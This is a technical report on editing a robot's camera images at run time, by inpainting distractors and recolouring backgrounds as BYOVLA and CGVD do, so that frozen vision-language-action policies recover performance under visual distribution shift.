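# Editing a robot's camera images at run time to restore performance under visual distribution shift

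## Why a change of scene breaks a robot policy, and what editing the image is meant to do

A robot policy is a learned program that maps camera images, and often a written instruction, to a robot's movements. Policies tend to fail when a scene looks different from those in their training data, even if the task is no harder. One remedy is to edit the camera image at run time, while the robot works, before the policy receives it. Software can paint out a stray object, recolour a wall, or replace an unfamiliar object with a familiar one. This approach needs no new demonstrations, and researchers call the policy frozen because its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed.

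Most image-based policies learn by imitation. A person steers the arm through a task many times while a computer records the camera images and the arm's movements. Training then adjusts the policy's weights until, given a recorded image, it outputs something close to the movement the person made at that moment. Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentron*, fine-tuned π0.5 on 1,793 such demonstrations, just over nine hours in all, covering three tasks: setting a cup on a saucer, folding a towel and putting a flower in a vase. π0.5 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers train VLAs on a broad mix of internet data and robot demonstrations before adapting them to a particular robot.

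At each time step, the policy receives an observation, here mainly one or more camera images, and returns an action. For a typical arm, the action is seven numbers: three for how far the gripper should move, three for how it should turn, and one for opening or closing it. Many policies predict several future actions at once, called an action chunk. The robot can carry out the whole chunk before the policy processes another image, so one misleading image can spoil several movements in a row.

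In *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024) instructed a small robot arm in a toy kitchen to place a carrot on a yellow plate, a task this report uses as its running example. The policy was Octo, an open VLA from 2024. In the bare scene it succeeded in 67% of trials. This is its nominal performance, meaning its success rate in a scene like those it was trained on, with no distracting objects in view. The experimenters then added an orange, a blue towel, a knife, a green cup and a donut. None of these changed the path the arm had to take, but the success rate dropped sharply. The policy usually failed by closing the gripper too early or missing the carrot on approach, although the carrot's starting position varied by only 1 to 3 cm between trials, less than the width of the open gripper.

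Imitation training doesn't identify which pixels matter. If every demonstration shows the same white tiles behind the same stove, the tiles correlate with the right movement as reliably as the carrot does, and the policy can come to depend on both. Tandon and colleagues blame the narrowness of the demonstrations, many of which repeat the same surfaces and objects even though these carry little information about the task. Errors also compound, because a slightly wrong movement takes the arm to a position that the demonstrations rarely covered, which makes the next image even less familiar.

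Policies often rely on different parts of an image than a person would. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten policies on altered versions of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. When they changed an instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, with both in the scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry on with the original task. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) found that partly or wholly covering the target object in the image lowered π0.5's success rate only from 97.2% to 93.4%, presumably because the policy had learned where the target usually stands. Covering the gripper and the points where it touches things lowered success to 47.5%. Policies also seem to infer the arm's position from the image. When Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, gave one policy fully corrupted data on the arm's pose,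 its success rate on the tasks tested stayed at 97%.

Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the observations a policy meets in use and those it met in training. An observation is out of distribution when the difference is large enough to make the policy's output unreliable. In the carrot kitchen the shift can come about in five ways:

- someone leaves an orange and a towel on the counter (new objects, or distractors if they have no bearing on the task);
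- yellow tiles replace the white ones (new background);
- evening sun comes through the window (new lighting);
- a knock turns the camera on its mount (new camera position);
- the owner runs the same policy on another make of arm, so that an unfamiliar gripper appears in the picture (different robot).

New objects, tiles and lighting don't change the geometry, so the carrot sits at the same place in the image and the same movement reaches it. A moved camera or a different arm changes which movement reaches a given point in the image. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) use much the same distinction to explain their results in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*.

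### How much unedited policies lose

Simulation gives the cleanest comparison because a program can change one thing at a time. The table shows percentage success rates on LIBERO-Plus for two policies that Fei and colleagues tested and two that Wang and colleagues ran about a year later.

| Policy | No shift | Lighting | Background | Object layout | Camera | Arm's starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
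| π0 (Fei and colleagues) | 94.2 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 70.4 | 15.8 | 6.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (Fei and colleagues) | 97.1 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 77.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 |
| GR00T-N1.7 (Wang and colleagues) | 97.9 | 94.9 | 93.7 | 74.9 | 64.4 | 38.4 |
| π0.5 (Wang and colleagues) | 96.5 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 86.5 | 70.6 | 75.1 |

Changes in lighting now cause few failures on this benchmark. Across the six policies that Wang and colleagues tested, success averaged 95% under changed light and 58% under a changed camera. The gap can be far wider for a single policy. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) introduces one that loses 1.6 points under changed lighting, 1.1 under a changed background and 78.8 under a changed camera. Wang and colleagues describe the last column of the table as robot appearance or embodiment, but in LIBERO-Plus it means that the same arm starts from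 a different pose, so the column doesn't measure how well a policy works on a different robot.

The number of cameras affects all of these figures. Many policies also use a wrist camera, which is not disturbed when the fixed camera is knocked. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the fixed camera, three policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) masks the wrist camera in its tests because it treats that camera as a shortcut around the shift under study.

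Cui and colleagues altered the hardware instead of the scene, changing eleven properties of the robot's set-up at five levels of severity. Pooled success fell from 93.2% with no change to 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the highest. At the middle level, moving the fixed camera to a new mount was the most harmful change and nearly halved success. Some of the faults, such as a wrong calibration between camera and arm, leave the image unchanged. Extra training on visual disturbances did not help with those faults, and an image edit has no visual change to correct.

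On physical robots the ranking looks different, with distractors causing the largest drop in success. The π0.5 policy of Tandon and colleagues succeeded in 66.7% of 150 trials in its original setting, in 50.7% when a reflective steel surface replaced the wooden one, and in 18.0% when irrelevant objects were present. The contrast was sharpest on the cup task, with 86% success in the original setting, 78% on steel and 16% with distractors. These results come from one trained policy per task, so they give little indication of how much success would vary between training runs. *Ego Guidance* (2026) reports a similar fall on two other tasks, where π0.5 went from 18 successes in 20 trials to 12 under changed lighting, 9 with a checkered tablecloth and 7 with a similar object beside the target (for instance, a carrot next to a cucumber). Twenty trials are too few to rank the three shifts firmly,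 but the fall from 18 to 7 is hard to attribute to chance.

*Distracted Robot* (Rasouli, Alban and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of clutter using 6,000 simulated scenes with up to twelve household objects scattered around the target. Success fell from 71.1% to 47.0% for the policy π0, from 74.3% to 48.0% for CogACT, and from 58.7% to 24.0% for SpatialVLA. Most of the drop came with the first five objects. Arms reached for the wrong object, in one scene a screwdriver instead of a spoon, and on a physical robot a single distractor was sometimes enough to cause this mistake. But not all of this loss is visual. Under π0, the arm touched a distractor in 84% of the simulated scenes, and some objects hid up to half of the target. Editing the image would leave those objects on the table, so these figures overstate how much performance an edit could restore.

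Studies disagree about which distractors make policies fail. Song, Kodagoda and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*, find that failures concentrate on objects resembling the target. With 18 such objects around a spoon, π0 had a success rate of 43.0%. *LIBERO-VPro* finds that policies handle look-alikes fairly well but fail when a competing object stands where the target usually stands. Training data may explain the difference. The policies in *LIBERO-VPro* learned from LIBERO's own demonstrations, where layouts repeat, so they could remember the target's position instead of recognizing the target. Song and colleagues tested their policies on tasks from Bridge, a separate collection of robot demonstrations. This explanation is a guess, and testing it would require training the same policy separately on each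 kind of data.

An unlucky arrangement of objects can also cause many more failures than tests with random changes suggest. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, placed everyday images such as barcodes on a simulated tabletop. π0.5 failed in 4% of trials without the images, in 12% with them at random positions, and in 46% with them at positions that a search had identified as harmful. The worst position will rarely occur in a household, but many different positions will occur over months of use.

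The problem was already apparent in 2024, when the paper that introduced OpenVLA, another open VLA, reported that Octo's success rate fell from 60% to 29% in tests with distractors and with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds. Policies have since become much better at their nominal tasks, but a cluttered table can still more than halve their success rate. Collecting more data helps, but *StableVLA*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, starts from the premise that no training set can cover every disturbance. Hancock and colleagues also cite the cost of gathering demonstrations and of fine-tuning models with billions of weights. These limits are why researchers are interested in changing the image and leaving the policy as it is.

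### What an edited image should achieve

A policy *f* takes an observation *o* and an instruction *l*, and the robot carries out the actions *f*(*o*, *l*). An input edit is a function ρ that changes the observation first, so that the robot carries out *f*(ρ(*o*), *l*) instead. Hancock and colleagues use this formulation, and their ρ depends on the policy because it alters only the irrelevant regions that the policy reacts to. Song and colleagues use a nearly identical formulation in which the edit depends on the instruction. If the instruction mentions a carrot and a plate, those objects must stay, and other objects become candidates for removal.

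To say when an edit is good, imagine a second image, *o*\*. It shows the same moment, with the carrot, the plate and the arm exactly where they are, but with surroundings like those in the training data. The edit is good if

*f*(ρ(*o*), *l*) ≈ *f*(*o*\*, *l*),

that is, if the policy acts on the edited image as it would have acted in the training-like version of the scene. Some policies, Octo among them, draw their actions at random from a distribution, and for those the two distributions should match.

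The camera never captures *o*\*, the image of the kitchen without the orange, because the orange is there when the robot is working. The robot therefore cannot compare its edited image with the correct one while it works. Developers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how much the robot's actions change when part of the image changes, or how often the robot succeeds over many trials with and without the edit.

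The condition also concerns the policy's actions, not the image's appearance, so a patch that looks seamless to a person may still disrupt the policy, and a crude one may do no harm. *o*\* need not show an empty table. On the carrot task, Song and colleagues found that unedited policies did slightly better with a moderate number of distractors than with none, probably because their training scenes were full of objects, and that removing the clutter made results worse. Even a perfect edit only restores the policy's nominal performance, so Octo, at 67%, would still fail to deliver the carrot about one time in three.

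Edits come in two families. The first removes or recolours irrelevant parts of the image. Software can replace the orange and the towel with generated pixels that continue the counter behind them, a step called inpainting, or give the yellow tiles a neutral colour. BYOVLA (Hancock and colleagues) and CGVD (Song and colleagues) both work this way. The second family replaces unfamiliar things with familiar ones. If the policy never saw this kind of carrot in training, painting it out would remove the object the robot has to handle, so the edit draws a familiar carrot in its place. Hancock and colleagues credit this approach to ROSO, a 2023 method and the only earlier work they knew of that relied purely on run-time changes to a manipulation policy's camera image. Neither family suits a moved camera, the visual change that reduced performance most in the simulated tests. Almost everything in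 the image shifts, so the edit would have to redraw the whole view from the camera's original position.

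## Choosing which parts of the image to edit

BYOVLA edits a region only if it is irrelevant to the task and the policy reacts to it. The first condition is meant to prevent edits to objects the task requires, such as the carrot, however strongly they affect the arm's movements. The second condition rules out editing an irrelevant knife on the counter if the arm moves the same way with or without it, since painting it out would gain nothing and might leave an artefact that was not in the original scene. In one trial that Hancock and colleagues illustrate, BYOVLA painted out the towel, the orange and the donut and left the knife and the cup.

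CGVD removes every distractor it finds, based only on relevance. Also checking the policy's reaction may help some policies more than others. In tests by Hancock and colleagues, Octo regained its nominal success rate only with this check, while OpenVLA improved about equally with and without it.

### Relevance to the task

To identify irrelevant parts of the image, BYOVLA uses GPT-4o, a vision-language model (VLM) that answers questions about images in text. The prompt contains five examples, each with a photograph of the toy kitchen, an instruction and a correct answer. In the example for putting a strawberry in a bowl, the answer lists a hot dog and broccoli as irrelevant objects, and the white counter, the wall, the stovetop and the black sink as irrelevant backgrounds. GPT-4o then receives the first image of the new trial and lists its irrelevant objects and backgrounds, using one or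 two words per item. The distinction matters because BYOVLA paints out objects but recolours backgrounds. Hancock and colleagues tested object and background distractions separately, so their results don't show how well GPT-4o distinguishes the two.

BYOVLA uses Grounded-SAM2 to turn the list of words into a set of pixels, called a mask. Grounded-SAM2 combines a detector that draws a box around whatever matches a phrase with a segmentation model that traces the object inside the box. BYOVLA accepts matches with a confidence of at least 0.4. The names don't have to be exact. For the carrot scene, GPT-4o returned orange, blue mat, spatula, donut and cup, calling the towel a mat and, apparently, the knife a spatula, but BYOVLA still painted out the towel.

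Song and colleagues designed CGVD to work without a VLM. A fixed rule extracts a target and an anchor from the instruction, such as the spoon and the towel in "put spoon on towel". These and the robot form the safe set, which must stay visible. A distractor set lists categories that may appear as clutter, such as spatula, fork and knife. CGVD then gets masks for both sets from Meta's *SAM 3*, a segmentation model that finds every instance of whatever a short phrase describes.

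The instruction can supply the safe set, but an instruction like "put spoon on towel" doesn't name distractors such as a spatula. Song and colleagues do not explain where their list of distractor categories comes from. In their simulator, the experimenters place the clutter, so they can know its names in advance. A robot in a home would need either a predefined list of household objects, which will miss unexpected ones, or a VLM to name what is in view, which brings back the dependence that CGVD's design avoids.

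SAM 3 also handles each phrase separately, so a search for "spoon" may return the spatula as well. If CGVD then protected the spatula in place of the spoon, the edit could erase the very object the robot has to pick up. To prevent this, it gives each candidate *s* a genuineness score:

*g*(*s*) = (confidence that *s* is the target) − (highest confidence that *s* is a distractor).

The subtracted term covers only distractor detections that overlap *s* by more than a set amount. CGVD then computes (1 + *g*) × (confidence that the patch is the target) for each connected patch of the target mask and keeps the patch with the highest score. In the table, the spatula's numbers come from Song and colleagues, and the two spoons are invented for comparison.

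| Object | Confidence as spoon | Confidence as distractor | Genuineness | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatula | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.30 | 0.42 |
| Spoon in plain view | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.28 |
| Spoon half hidden | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

A spoon in plain view is selected by a wide margin, but the half-hidden spoon narrowly misses selection, and the spatula would be protected instead. Because only one patch is kept, a fork that lies across the spoon and splits its visible part in two also leaves one half unprotected. On balance the refinement helps, at least in simulation. With 18 look-alikes around the spoon, the success rate was 77.5% with the refinement and 65.0% without it, over 200 trials each.

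CGVD then subtracts one mask from the other:

*M*(edit) = dilate(*M*(distractors), *r*₁) \ dilate(*M*(safe), *r*₂), with *r*₂ ≥ *r*₁.

Dilating a mask means growing it outwards by a number of pixels, and the backslash means "except for". Growing the distractor mask covers the edges of an object that the segmentation model traced too tightly. Growing the safe mask at least as far leaves a protective margin around the spoon. Suppose *r*₁ is 4 pixels, *r*₂ is 6, and a fork lies 8 pixels from the spoon. The whole fork is removed, and the spoon keeps 6 pixels of its real surroundings. If the fork is only 3 pixels away, a 3-pixel-wide strip of it stays in the image.

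Song and colleagues present this subtraction as a guarantee that the edit cannot change the target, and they criticize BYOVLA for offering only probabilistic protection. The criticism is fair. If GPT-4o mistakenly lists the carrot as irrelevant, checking the policy's reaction is unlikely to stop BYOVLA from editing it, because the policy probably reacts to the carrot more than to anything else on the list. But CGVD's guarantee covers only the pixels in the safe mask, so the subtraction doesn't protect the spoon if SAM 3 fails to find it.

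Papers also disagree about which parts of the image are relevant. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats the robot, the task objects and the surfaces that support them as relevant, and everything else, such as wall colours, reflections and distractor objects, as a nuisance. BYOVLA's examples class the counter and the stovetop as irrelevant. Experiments that hide parts of the image favour counting more of it as relevant. When *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) masked the background in simulated tasks, the average success rate fell for every policy tested, apparently because the policies used the layout of the scene. Replacing the whole robot with background lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 69 percentage points, compared with 48 for replacing the target object. Some of this loss may come from the unfamiliar look of a masked image rather than from the missing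 information.

### The policy's reaction

To find out whether the policy reacts to a region, BYOVLA uses a sensitivity probe. It disturbs that region alone, runs the policy on the original and the disturbed image, and compares the actions. The sensitivity of the policy to region *r* in observation *o* is

Δ(*o*, *r*) = 1/(*K* · *T*ₐ) · Σ √(*w*₁*d*₁² + *w*₂*d*₂² + … + *w*₇*d*₇²),

where the sum runs over all *K* samples and all *T*ₐ actions in each sample. The symbols mean the following:

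- *T*ₐ is the number of actions in a chunk, 3 for Octo in these tests;
- *K* is the number of chunks sampled from the policy for each image, 5 for Octo and 1 for OpenVLA, which always returns the same action for the same image;
- *d*₁ to *d*₇ are the differences between an action for the original image and the matching action for the disturbed one, in the seven numbers that make up an action;
- *w*₁ to *w*₇ are weights that the user chooses.

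Hancock and colleagues set the three movement weights to 1 and the others to 0. The square root is then the distance, in metres, between the two movements.

Suppose the policy returns two actions per chunk and one sample is enough. With the orange blurred, the first movement ends 3 mm to the left of where it ends with the original image, and the second ends 4 mm to the left. The sensitivity is the average, (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5 mm. This is above BYOVLA's 2 mm threshold for objects, so BYOVLA paints out the orange.

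The formula printed in the paper doesn't quite give this result, because its sum runs from 0 to *T*ₐ, so the number of terms is one more than the divisor. If *T*ₐ were the index of the last action, the two-action example would give 7 mm, and the formula would divide by zero for OpenVLA, which has a single action. Reading *T*ₐ as the number of actions avoids both problems.

Hancock and colleagues give the gripper no weight because, they argue, gripper and rotation commands matter little when the arm starts right above the object. Yet Octo often failed by closing the gripper too early. If the donut makes the gripper close too early without changing the arm's path, the donut's sensitivity is zero and it stays in the image.

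The policy's randomness inflates the scores. Two chunks that Octo draws from the same untouched image differ a little, and these differences don't cancel because the formula averages distances, which are never negative. If the samples had a standard deviation of 1 mm along each axis, a region with no influence would score about 2.3 mm, which is above the threshold. The real scatter in the carrot scene must have been smaller, since the knife and the cup stayed below 2 mm. More samples make the score steadier but don't remove this inflation.

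In *ActGaze*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem in a similar probe by using the same random draws for both images, so only the image differs. They aim to train a policy to attend to the right places, not to edit its input, but the same precaution would work at run time for any policy whose random draws the user can fix.

BYOVLA disturbs objects with a Gaussian blur and backgrounds with random noise in the colour channels. Hancock and colleagues found that blurring backgrounds hardly changed the arm's movements, perhaps because a wall looks much the same when blurred. To test whether the exact disturbance matters, they drew several blur strengths at random instead of sampling several actions for one strength, and BYOVLA's success rate on the carrot task barely changed.

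The probe blurs an object, but the edit removes it, and the policy's response to blurring can be weaker or stronger than its response to removal. The policy may ignore the blur but depend on the colour, since a blurred orange is still an orange-coloured patch. Or it may react to the blur itself because nothing in its training data looked blurred. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility in their own method and therefore use only the relative size of the responses within an image. BYOVLA lacks this protection because it compares each response with a fixed threshold.

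### Setting the threshold

Hancock and colleagues began with images from 60 environments in BridgeData V2, which supplied much of Octo's training data. They blurred the irrelevant objects one at a time, calculated the sensitivity for each, and set the initial threshold at the upper quartile, about 5 mm, which a quarter of the objects exceeded. The environments differ in physical scale, so the researchers then ran a few trials in their own toy kitchen and lowered the threshold to 2 mm. The same procedure gave 1 mm for backgrounds. Tuning the thresholds in the kitchen used for the tests also affects how far the results can be trusted.

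Each action is a movement relative to the last position, so even errors of 2 mm, which are small compared with a carrot, can add up. Ten actions that all err by 2 mm in the same direction put the gripper 2 cm off, whereas errors in different directions largely cancel. The formula gives the same score in both cases because it uses only the length of each difference.

The quartile also has no direct connection to failure. It identifies the objects that disturb the policy most in a typical scene, but the number of objects that matter may vary from none to many between scenes. There is also little reason to expect one value to suit every policy. Hancock and colleagues used the same thresholds for OpenVLA and Octo, although the two produce actions in different ways.

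As a better method, they propose conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a threshold with a known error rate. A developer would collect sensitivity scores from *n* regions that make no difference to the policy's success, and choose α, the acceptable share of such regions to edit needlessly. The developer would then sort the scores in ascending order and set the threshold to the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 60 regions and α = 10%, the threshold is the 55th score, and the score of a new region of this kind will exceed it at most 10% of the time.

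The guarantee holds only if the new region comes from the same kind of scene as the 60 regions. That condition fails in an unfamiliar kitchen, which is where the edit is supposed to help. The method would also limit only needless edits, not the number of harmful regions left in the image. It would require first establishing which regions are harmless, probably through many trials. Nobody appears to have published a conformal threshold for this purpose since the 2024 proposal.

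### Attention maps as a substitute for the probe

With five objects and five samples per image, the probe requires Octo to produce 30 action chunks before the edit can begin. The policy's internal values seem to offer a faster way to choose what to edit. Octo and most VLAs are transformers. These networks divide the image into patches and calculate attention weights, which set how much each patch contributes to the next stage of processing. GradCAM, a 2017 method for explaining image classifiers, combines internal values of this kind with gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a value changed slightly.

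Hancock and colleagues built a version of BYOVLA that used GradCAM in place of the probe. They took the attention weights between the instruction and Octo's 256 image patches at layer 6, halfway through the network, and multiplied each weight by its gradient. Averaging the results gave a 16-by-16 map of the image. They kept the locations with values in the top quarter of the map's range and painted out any irrelevant objects there. In the trial they illustrate, the map missed most of the irrelevant objects that affected Octo, and the arm closed its gripper too early.

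Several things could explain the failure. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but removing an orange is a large change. The cut-off is relative, so a strong response to the carrot can push every distractor below the cut-off. The map is also coarse, since each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. Gradient methods can give different results at different layers, and Hancock and colleagues tried only one layer of one policy. They infer that the map was incomplete mainly because the success rate stayed below the nominal rate. Their result is stronger evidence against this use of GradCAM than against gradient methods in general.

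Later work gives more reason to doubt attention as a guide. Zhu and colleagues had four people mark the regions that matter in images from four precise insertion and assembly tasks. Only 16.3% of π0.5's attention fell inside the marked regions, compared with 40.3% of the weight assigned by a small network trained on the results of their blur probe. This supports using the probe to find what matters for the task, but it doesn't prove that the probe is better at finding what the policy depends on, because people chose the regions and a policy may well depend on something they consider irrelevant.

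Shi and colleagues found that π0.5 placed about 63% of its attention on the robot and the task objects. This is much higher than the figure from Zhu and colleagues, but Shi and colleagues counted the whole robot and whole objects, while Zhu and colleagues counted small areas such as the rim of an opening. Masking the background still made the policy fail more often, so attention to the right objects doesn't show that the rest of the image has no effect on the policy. Zhang and colleagues likewise object that, in general, attention indicates where a model focuses but doesn't establish that its actions depend on what is there.

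### Regions that the selection misses

BYOVLA can probe only what GPT-4o has listed. When the task was to put an eggplant in a pot, GPT-4o often left out the silver lids on the stovetop, and Hancock and colleagues think this helps explain why OpenVLA did not return to its nominal success rate. A VLM prompted to list irrelevant objects might also miss distractions without an obvious name, such as the strong reflections from a metal plate around the target opening in one of Zhu and colleagues' tasks.

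A probe can also work without naming objects. Zhu and colleagues blur small square blocks of the image, each covering 1/64 of a camera view. Blurring them could reveal that the policy reacts to a reflection, but a person or a VLM would still have to decide whether the reflection matters for the task. The method in the 2025 paper *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* instead uses a world model, a program that predicts future images, and looks for unfamiliar objects in its predictions.

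Even a correct list doesn't help if the segmentation model can't find the objects on it. Meta reports that SAM 3 reaches 75–80% of human performance on Meta's own benchmark for finding objects from short phrases. Misses by the VLM and the segmentation model also compound. If the VLM lists 90% of the distractors and the segmentation model finds 90% of those, the edit covers 81% of all distractors. With five distractors on the counter, the chance of catching all five is only about 35%, assuming that misses are independent.

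Probing one region at a time can also miss distractors when any one of them is enough to cause the error. Suppose two donuts lie beside the carrot, and seeing either or both shifts the arm by 6 mm. Blurring only one changes nothing, because the other is still visible. Both donuts therefore score zero and stay in the image, and the arm keeps missing the carrot. Zhu and colleagues note the underlying problem, that other parts of the image can compensate for a hidden one. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since the seven objects in the eggplant scene form 127 possible groups.

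Zhang and colleagues sample the combinations instead. They blur a random selection of regions together, measure the squared change in the action, credit that change to every region in the selection, and repeat with new selections. If each region has an even chance of being blurred, the right donut is blurred in half of the selections that include the left one, so each donut scores 18 mm² (half of 6²) rather than the zero it got from the single-region probe. The scores are noisy because each one also includes the effects of whatever else was blurred, including the carrot. Zhang and colleagues report that their scores explain a policy's actions more faithfully than earlier methods, but they use them to diagnose policies offline. At run time, blurring all the irrelevant regions at once would take less computation and would show whether they have a joint effect, but not which of them cause it.

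A large change in the action doesn't show whether the region was helping or hurting the policy. Zhu and colleagues distinguish the two by comparing each action with the one a person took in the demonstration, since blurring a harmful region should bring the actions closer together. But a robot working in a new scene has no demonstration to compare with. *StageCraft* (2026) instead has a VLM examine the policy's earlier successes and failures and pick objects to remove, so a distractor that the policy can handle can stay in the scene. Judging objects by outcomes is closer to what the user cares about, but it requires failures to learn from.

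The regions that need editing may also change during a trial. BYOVLA selected its regions from the first image and kept them to the end. Repeating the probe throughout the trial did not help on the carrot task, but that task is short, and only the robot and the carrot moved. Repeating it may help on longer tasks. When Shi and colleagues tracked π0.5's attention as it followed an instruction to turn on a stove and then put a moka pot on it, the attention moved from the stove to the pot. A distractor beside the pot might therefore have no effect on the policy at the first image but disrupt the second half of the task.

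## Removing objects and recolouring backgrounds

Once BYOVLA has selected the orange, the towel and the donut on the counter, it removes them from the image by enlarging each object's mask and inpainting the masked area. It then passes the result to the policy. For a background such as a tiled wall, it paints the whole region a single colour instead. A mask over the whole wall leaves hardly any wall outside it for an inpainting network to continue, and any tiles that remain are the ones BYOVLA is meant to remove.

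### Filling the hole behind an object

BYOVLA removes objects with *Inpaint Anything* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a publicly available tool that combines existing models. A user clicks on an object, a segmentation model traces it, and an inpainting network erases it. In BYOVLA, a mask from Grounded-SAM2 replaces the click.

Like CGVD, BYOVLA enlarges its masks to cover edges that the segmentation model missed. Hancock and colleagues used a dilation size of 10 pixels, which left the fewest visible flaws in their experiments. Without a margin, a thin orange rim could remain around the hole. The inpainting network fills the hole by continuing whatever surrounds it, so it might spread that colour over the counter.

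A margin can also be too wide. *Benchmarking Single-Step Inpainting Methods for Multi-Object 3D Gaussian Splatting Scenes* (Dröge, Curreli and colleagues, 2026) compared inpainting models as a step in reconstructing three scenes in 3D. Masks that were too small left traces of the removed object, and masks that were too large also erased neighbouring objects. In the toy kitchen, too large a mask might erase the carrot. CGVD's protective margin guards against this, but BYOVLA has no equivalent.

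CGVD fills its holes with LaMa, an inpainting network from 2021. Inpaint Anything also uses LaMa when it removes an object, so the two methods probably share the same network. They differ in how often they use it. BYOVLA segments and inpaints each new camera image. CGVD inpaints only the first image of a trial and stores the result as a clean scene. At every later step it mixes this scene with the live image:

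edited image = α × clean scene + (1 − α) × live image.

Here α is 1 well inside a distractor's mask and 0 well outside it. CGVD blurs the mask, so α changes gradually at the edge and the generated counter fades into the real one.

The arm needs separate handling. If it stood partly in front of the towel in the first image and the clean scene included it, a copy of the arm in its starting position would remain over the towel's place for the rest of the trial. CGVD therefore paints out both the robot and the distractors when it makes the clean scene, then copies the robot from the live image onto each blended image. Song and colleagues took the robot's exact outline from their simulator. On a physical robot, SAM 3 would have to find the outline, which they expect to work about as well but didn't test.

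### How LaMa differs from diffusion models

Suvorov, Logacheva and colleagues (2021), in *Resolution-robust Large Mask Inpainting with Fourier Convolutions*, designed LaMa to fill large holes in a single pass. It takes the mask and the image with the hole blanked out, and outputs the completed image. In an ordinary convolutional network, each early layer combines only neighbouring pixels, so in the middle of a large hole it has only missing pixels to combine. LaMa's layers also apply a Fourier transform, which represents the image as a sum of waves that span the whole picture, so even the first layers can use pixels from the far side of the hole. This makes LaMa good at continuing repeated patterns, such as bricks and windows. A version with ordinary convolutions did clearly worse on wide holes, even though it had 46 million weights to LaMa's 27 million.

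A diffusion model instead generates the fill from random noise, typically over many steps and guided by a text prompt. It can produce finer detail than LaMa, whose fills are rather smooth, but it may also invent content. BrushNet, a diffusion model that Dröge and colleagues tested, added a new object where they wanted plain background. For a robot, that would replace one distractor with another. PowerPaint, a second diffusion model, filled the holes more convincingly but shifted the colours slightly, so the filled area often remained visible. Diffusion models may also draw the counter differently each time they start from new noise. Because BYOVLA inpaints each image afresh, the patch where the donut stood could flicker from one image to the next.

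Speed is a weaker reason to choose LaMa than it used to be. *MILD* (2025), a paper on erasing people from photographs, reports average times per image of 1.50 seconds for LaMa and, among diffusion models, 1.79 for SDXL Inpaint and 6.21 for PowerPaint. *OSOR* (2026) introduces a diffusion method that needs only one step. LaMa's quality is still better than its age would suggest. In *MILD*, 20 people judged the erasures and accepted 63% of LaMa's and 54% of PowerPaint's, compared with 78% for the paper's own new method.

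LaMa fills only the area inside the mask, so an object's shadow or reflection can remain after the object is removed. *Controllable Multi-Object Insertion for Detection Data Augmentation* (2026) compares four removal methods. It rates LaMa the most efficient and ObjectClear, a newer diffusion method, the best at removing shadows and reflections along with the object. This could matter on a shiny stovetop, where using LaMa to paint out a lid may leave its reflection.

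### Finding a colour for the background

Suppose yellow tiles have replaced the white ones, and the probe gives a sensitivity above BYOVLA's 1 mm threshold for backgrounds. BYOVLA then goes through a loop:

1. It fills the tiled region with a random neutral colour.
2. It repeats the sensitivity probe on the recoloured region, again with random noise.
3. If the sensitivity is below 1 mm, it keeps the colour. Otherwise it tries another.

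Hancock and colleagues would like the new background to match the training data, but they choose colours at random because the range of colours in that data is hard to specify. The loop tests whether the policy's actions stay steady when noise disturbs the new colour, but steady actions can still be wrong.

Suppose the policy would correctly move the arm 20 mm towards the carrot if the tiles were white. With yellow tiles it moves the arm 14 mm, and noise changes this by 3 mm. With grey paint it moves the arm 9 mm, and noise changes this by 0.5 mm. The loop accepts the grey paint even though the movement is now further from the correct 20 mm. BYOVLA can't detect the mistake, because it has no image of the same moment with white tiles.

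There is some reason to expect a policy to respond more steadily to familiar colours, since one trained on many images of grey walls could have learned that small variations in grey don't matter. But an unfamiliar colour might also make a policy respond in much the same way whatever the details of the image, and that colour would pass the test too. Hancock and colleagues did not check how closely the accepted colours resembled those in the training data.

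Octo's randomness makes the sensitivity score vary, so repeated attempts increase the chance that an unsuitable colour passes by luck. If each unsuitable colour has a one in five chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five passes is 67%. Retesting an accepted colour with new noise and new action samples would reduce this risk but require more computation.

As future work, Hancock and colleagues propose the more direct approach of replacing the background with one from the policy's training data. The edit would then aim to make the image resemble those the policy was trained on, but the software would still have to fit the new background to the camera's view.

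### BYOVLA on a physical arm

Hancock and colleagues tested both kinds of edit on a WidowX 250S arm. Octo did the carrot task, with either the five distractors from the running example or yellow tiles. OpenVLA put an eggplant in a pot, with either seven distractors (three silver lids, olive oil, black pepper, grapes and a pink plate) or brown bricks behind the stove. The distractors came from the object catalogue of BridgeData V2, which is part of both policies' training data. The experimenters chose realistic distractions that weakened the policies, which left room for an edit to help. An edit might recover less performance in a household scene picked at random.

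Octo's success rate fell from 67% in the bare scene to about 27% with the five distractors, and BYOVLA brought it back to roughly the original level. With 30 trials per method, these rates correspond to about 20, 8 and 20 successes, and a gap of 12 is hard to attribute to chance. On the yellow tiles, recolouring raised Octo's success rate by about 25 percentage points, but with only 15 trials per method, that is about four more successes, which is much weaker evidence.

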